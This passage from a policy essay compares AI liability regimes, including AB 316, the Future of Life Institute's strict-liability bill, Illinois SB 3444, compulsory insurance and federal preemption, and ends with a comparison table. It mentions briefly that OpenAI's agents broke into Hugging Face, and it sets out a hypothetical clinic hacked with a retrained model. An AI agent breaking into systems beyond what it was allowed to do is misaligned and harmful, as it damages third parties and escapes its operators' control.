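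The Act does not cover free services. In a 1995 case on hospitals, India's Supreme Court held that the previous Act excluded care given free to everyone but protected patients treated free in a hospital that charged others. By the same reasoning, someone using the free version of a chatbot that also has paying subscribers has a decent argument that the Act protects them. Someone injured by free open weights has a much weaker argument, and a developer's internal use involves no consumer.

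### Removing the defence that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It does not change the definitions, and it covers all five structures because none of those three verbs requires a sale.

The law stops each firm in a chain from blaming a machine that nobody can sue. This saves claimants from having to litigate that defence and places almost no burden on careful developers. Critics can fairly say that the defence would seldom have worked anyway, since a program is not a legal person to whom a jury could assign fault.

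Barring the argument that "the model did it" does not give the patient a new claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to another firm's fault. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, which will often rest on the same evidence as the barred argument. A legislature could go further. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, also rules out the defence that an AI model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. That makes sense in a bill that imposes strict liability, but in a negligence case it would nearly abolish the requirement of foreseeability.

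### Strict liability for catastrophes

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs with blasting and the other activities for which American courts already impose strict liability, because nobody can fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure. A court could adopt that view without a statute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, would rather have legislatures do it, and published its model bill in July 2026. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable, but only for harm that reaches one of these thresholds:

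- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries count toward the bill's threshold whether they come from one event or from all of a developer's models over 12 months. A dosing error could therefore qualify in principle. At the earlier illustrative rate of two injuries per ten million questions, it would take 2.5 billion questions a year to injure 500 people. The bill would not apply if the error injured 499 patients, with a combined loss of €99.8 million, but it would cover the full €100 million if one more were injured. A patient relying on the bill would also have to find out about the other 499 injuries, and the developer may be the only firm that knows about them.

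The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for the bill on the grounds that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can hardly test the model. The bill therefore requires no proof of fault or defect, makes all the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly and severally liable, and voids any promise by another firm to indemnify them. Deployers, cloud hosts, universities and users are exempt from the new liability but remain subject to existing law.

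Because liability does not depend on a sale, the bill covers models that a developer uses only internally. However, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen below the bill's thresholds.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, objects that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The first objection is serious for catastrophes, which may cost more than a developer owns. The third follows from the model bill's terms. A developer would pay for a catastrophe that a careless deployer helped to cause, and could neither claim a contribution from the deployer under the bill nor enforce an indemnity. One way for the developer to control this risk would be to run the application itself. It could also make safeguards a condition of API access, and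 victims could still sue deployers for negligence. But the bill would work better if it allowed developers to recover money from careless deployers.

A separate rule for open releases covers only "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. Neither limit applies to hosted models. In the sixth year, a developer may therefore owe nothing for weights that thousands of people still run, but remain strictly liable for a hosted model of the same age that it could switch off at any time. If a legislature wants a time limit, it would do better to restart the period whenever the developer learns of a new danger and fails to publish a warning.

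The definition of a developer covers a parent company only if it has "day-to-day managerial authority" over the models' development or release. A rich company could therefore escape it by financing a separate laboratory, licensing its models and leaving the daily management to others. The same weakness has already appeared in American pollution law, which uses a similar test, from *Bestfoods*, for the parents of polluting subsidiaries.

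### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss

The model bill also uses computing power to decide which developers it covers. A frontier developer must have a frontier model and must have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bill puts that figure in square brackets so that each state can change it. It defines a frontier model by its capabilities, which must include handling at least two kinds of cognitive task and being able to cause a catastrophe. The institute's summary instead applies the 10<sup>26</sup> figure to the model itself.

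The difference became important on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under the summary's version, most of those models would be exempt, however many deaths they caused. Under the bill's text, a single larger run would make Anthropic a frontier developer, liable for its smaller models too if they were capable enough.

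Kaplan's statement does not settle whether Anthropic has made such a run. A reader replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" is consistent with some of the company's strongest models having used more. But the bill would not apply at all to an equally efficient developer that always stayed below the threshold.

Lowering the computation threshold would help for a while. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had supported a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a starting point for California's safety law, but has urged 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers since June. He accepted that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup>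 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and would fall below the lower threshold shortly afterwards.

Firms could also dispute how to count training operations. If a developer uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model on text and another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve it by trial and error, the total exceeds the threshold but neither stage does. The bill refers to "aggregate" resources without defining where one training run ends. The later stage can greatly affect a model's capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude models had nearly the same measured performance after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of final capabilities.

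For liability, the simplest solution may be to drop the computation test. Regulators need a threshold to estimate which models could cause a catastrophe before one happens. A court applies the bill afterwards, when that estimate is no longer needed, so the test would only exempt some of the developers whose models caused a catastrophe. Defenders of the test can answer that a small developer needs to know in advance whether it must insure against a billion-dollar claim. A legislature could meet that concern with an exemption based on revenue or research spending, counted across related companies.

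### Protection in return for safety duties

Other proposals address the opposite worry, that unlimited liability will discourage the development of useful models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, usually called SB 3444, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a test report, and follow the protocol before release. Alternatively, it could have relied on a similar protocol and agreed either to follow the EU's safety code for general-purpose models or to give a federal agency access for testing.

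Critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The Illinois bill and the Future of Life Institute's bill use similar figures for opposite purposes. Suppose an autonomous dispenser gives fatal overdoses through what would be criminal negligence in a human. If 99 patients die, their families can sue the developer for negligence under either bill. If 100 die, the families would no longer have to prove carelessness under the institute's bill, but they would lose their negligence claim under the Illinois bill.

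The best argument for the shield is that it gets developers to test and disclose before anything goes wrong, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards and may bankrupt the developer before every victim is paid. Its weakness is that the developer writes its own protocol, which needs only a high-level summary of its tests and thresholds, and the bill sets no minimum standard for either. A developer that carelessly omitted a cheap test would keep the shield as long as it had never promised to run that test. A legislature could fix this by requiring an outside body to approve the protocol, or by limiting the shield to strict liability, so that victims could still sue a careless developer.

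The shield covers frontier models, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer therefore gains by exceeding either threshold. If it has trained a model for $90 million with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, another $11 million of computing would buy protection against claims of a billion dollars or more. The bill does not distinguish between hosted and open models, so both qualify. A model kept for internal use probably does not qualify, because the developer must publish its report at the time of release.

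PPC Land describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a shift from resisting restrictive laws to backing one that critics consider unusually permissive. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, on 6 July. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that this law adds reporting requirements for large developers. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains, however, that it gives injured people no right to sue.

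In 2025, Dean Ball, who writes the Hyperdimensional newsletter, proposed a version with an outside check. Government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that chose to join. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The clinic whose computers an attacker broke into with a retrained model would therefore lose its claim against the developer, but the medication patient would lose nothing, because following a dose is not misuse.

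Private certifiers could adapt their standards faster than a legislature could change the law, which matters when the technology changes within months. But developers would choose and pay their certifier, and might choose a lenient one, as issuers of mortgage securities did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. Ball answers that the government can withdraw a lax certifier's licence. That works only if somebody notices the laxity before it leads to a disaster. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar scheme in 2025 but did not pass that year.

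### Compulsory insurance

If the only firm the patient can recover damages from has €50,000, she needs compulsory insurance, which already protects people injured by drivers without savings, because a better liability rule will not get her more money. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with adequate insurance and compensation of up to €2 million for a death or injury. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 proposals and postponed the question to a later review. None of the American bills described here requires insurance either.

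Insurance would also make deployers pay for their full risk. With the earlier figures, if premiums matched the risk, each deployer would pay €40,000 a year without the developer's safeguard and €10,000 with it, so deployers would have a reason to choose the safer model.

The main objection is that AI errors are correlated. Car accidents happen a few at a time, but if 100 deployers use one model, a faulty update could injure 1,000 patients in a day, at a cost of €200 million. Annual premiums of €40,000 from each deployer would total €4 million, so those losses would use up 50 years of premiums. One possible solution comes from American nuclear law, under which each reactor operator buys about $500 million of private cover and all the operators share losses above that amount, up to a limit. AI developers could share losses in the same way, although careful firms would pay for careless ones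 unless contributions reflected each firm's record.

Enforcement of an insurance requirement would depend on how the AI is supplied. An API developer could demand proof of insurance before issuing an access key, and a regulator could check a device before sale. Deployers that download open weights would be the easiest to miss. A rule that applied to use as well as supply would also cover models that firms use internally. Firms would have an incentive to look for cheap policies full of exclusions, so the law would have to specify what a policy must cover, including injuries caused by generative AI. Insurance also pays only when somebody is liable, and requiring it would not by itself settle whether a hosted app is a product.

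### The European Parliament and Altman's proposal

European lawmakers disagree about whether to go further than the Directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's coverage, reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split in a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants an act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

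Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Act imposes duties and fines but does not compensate anyone. The better argument against a new act is that the Directive already covers the most common serious case. The patient in Munich can claim her €200,000 under the Directive, and nobody yet knows how well its rules on evidence work for AI.

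A new act would matter more to those the Directive leaves out, such as a company whose servers an AI agent has damaged, a job applicant rejected by a model because of her ethnicity, or a patient given the wrong dose when a court treats the dosage advice as mere information. Van Sparrentak's version would also settle whether testing an unfinished model counts as use. The restored directive would do less, because claimants would still have to prove fault. The Parliament can ask for a law but cannot propose one, so the Commission would have to take the next step.

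OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea, according to the same report. He raised it after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and his framework would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc does not say who would pay, for what harm or under what standard of proof.

A test based on what a model can do would probably reach all five structures, including internal use, and would not reward efficient training. But the result would depend on how thoroughly the model is tested. A model may complete an attack only with its filters off, or only with more time and better tools. A developer that runs the test itself has a reason to stop early. Basing liability on what the model did would avoid this problem, as would having an outside body run the tests. The proposal also leaves out the dosing error, which requires no hacking skill.

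OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* would instead address the same risk by having governments require developers, hosting firms, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Dividing duties by control suits a chain of firms well, but a victim can get compensation under these duties only if she can sue a firm that breaches them.

### Federal law and the states

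Most American injury law is state law, so Congress could override many of these choices. President Trump warned the states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported six months later that Illinois and other states were regulating it anyway.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would override certain state laws for three years. The bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

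Which state laws the draft would block depends largely on the meaning of "targeting". Ordinary negligence law should survive because it applies to everyone. The draft would almost certainly block a law like the Future of Life Institute's bill, which declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. AB 316 falls in between, because it singles out AI but covers those who use it as well as those who develop it. A developer sued under any state rule would have reason to argue that the rule targets development.

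In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill but had not published its text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

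A duty that only an official can enforce gives injured people no compensation. In the earlier illustration, a federal law that removed state product liability for AI would cost the patient €40,000 on average. If it also removed negligence claims without creating a federal claim in their place, she would recover nothing.

A single national rule can set a minimum, as the AI LEAD Act would by displacing only conflicting state law and letting states give stronger protection. A patient in any state would then have at least the federal claim, but developers would have less certainty than if federal law overrode state law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework has to override state law because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. That concern has some basis, since developers serve the whole country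 with one model.

Other members of Congress want more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. In October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. All these federal proposals face the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

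### The options compared

A legislature can combine several of these rules because they address different gaps. For a single overdose, a product statute with compulsory insurance for deployers would close most of the gaps. The statute gives the patient a claim against a solvent developer, and the insurance pays when the patient cannot recover from that developer. The legislature could add strict liability for catastrophes without changing either, preferably with a test based on the harm rather than on computation.

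In the table, "yes" means that the rule applies to a structure, including where it protects the developer rather than the victim.

| Option | Hosted app | API | Device | Open weights | Internal use | Gap it closes | New boundary that firms could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Careless design only | Hosted AI escaping strict liability as a service; very low caps | Sale or distribution; which changes the developer anticipated |
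| India's consumer law | If paid for | Mainly the deployer | Yes | Rarely | No | Separate claims for a product and the service behind it | Free or paid supply |
| California's AB 316 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blaming the AI itself | Autonomy recast as unforeseeability |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Catastrophes | Catastrophes | Catastrophes | Foreseeable catastrophes, for five years | Catastrophes | Proof of fault; indemnities from smaller firms | Size of training runs; number of victims; daily management |
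| Illinois SB 3444 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | None for victims; limits developers' exposure | Weak protocols; extra computing to qualify |
| Safe harbour under private governance | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse, if certified | Probably not | None for victims; limits claims over misuse | Choice of a lenient certifier |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to enforce | If the rule covers use | Deployers that cannot pay | Exclusions and low limits in policies |
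| New EU liability act | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, in van Sparrentak's version | Possibly companies' losses and discrimination | Depends on the text |
| Altman's proposal | Capable models | Capable models | Capable models | Probably | Probably | Cyberattacks by a developer's own agents | How hard the developer tests |
| Federal override of state law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Different rules in different states | Whether a state law "targets" development |
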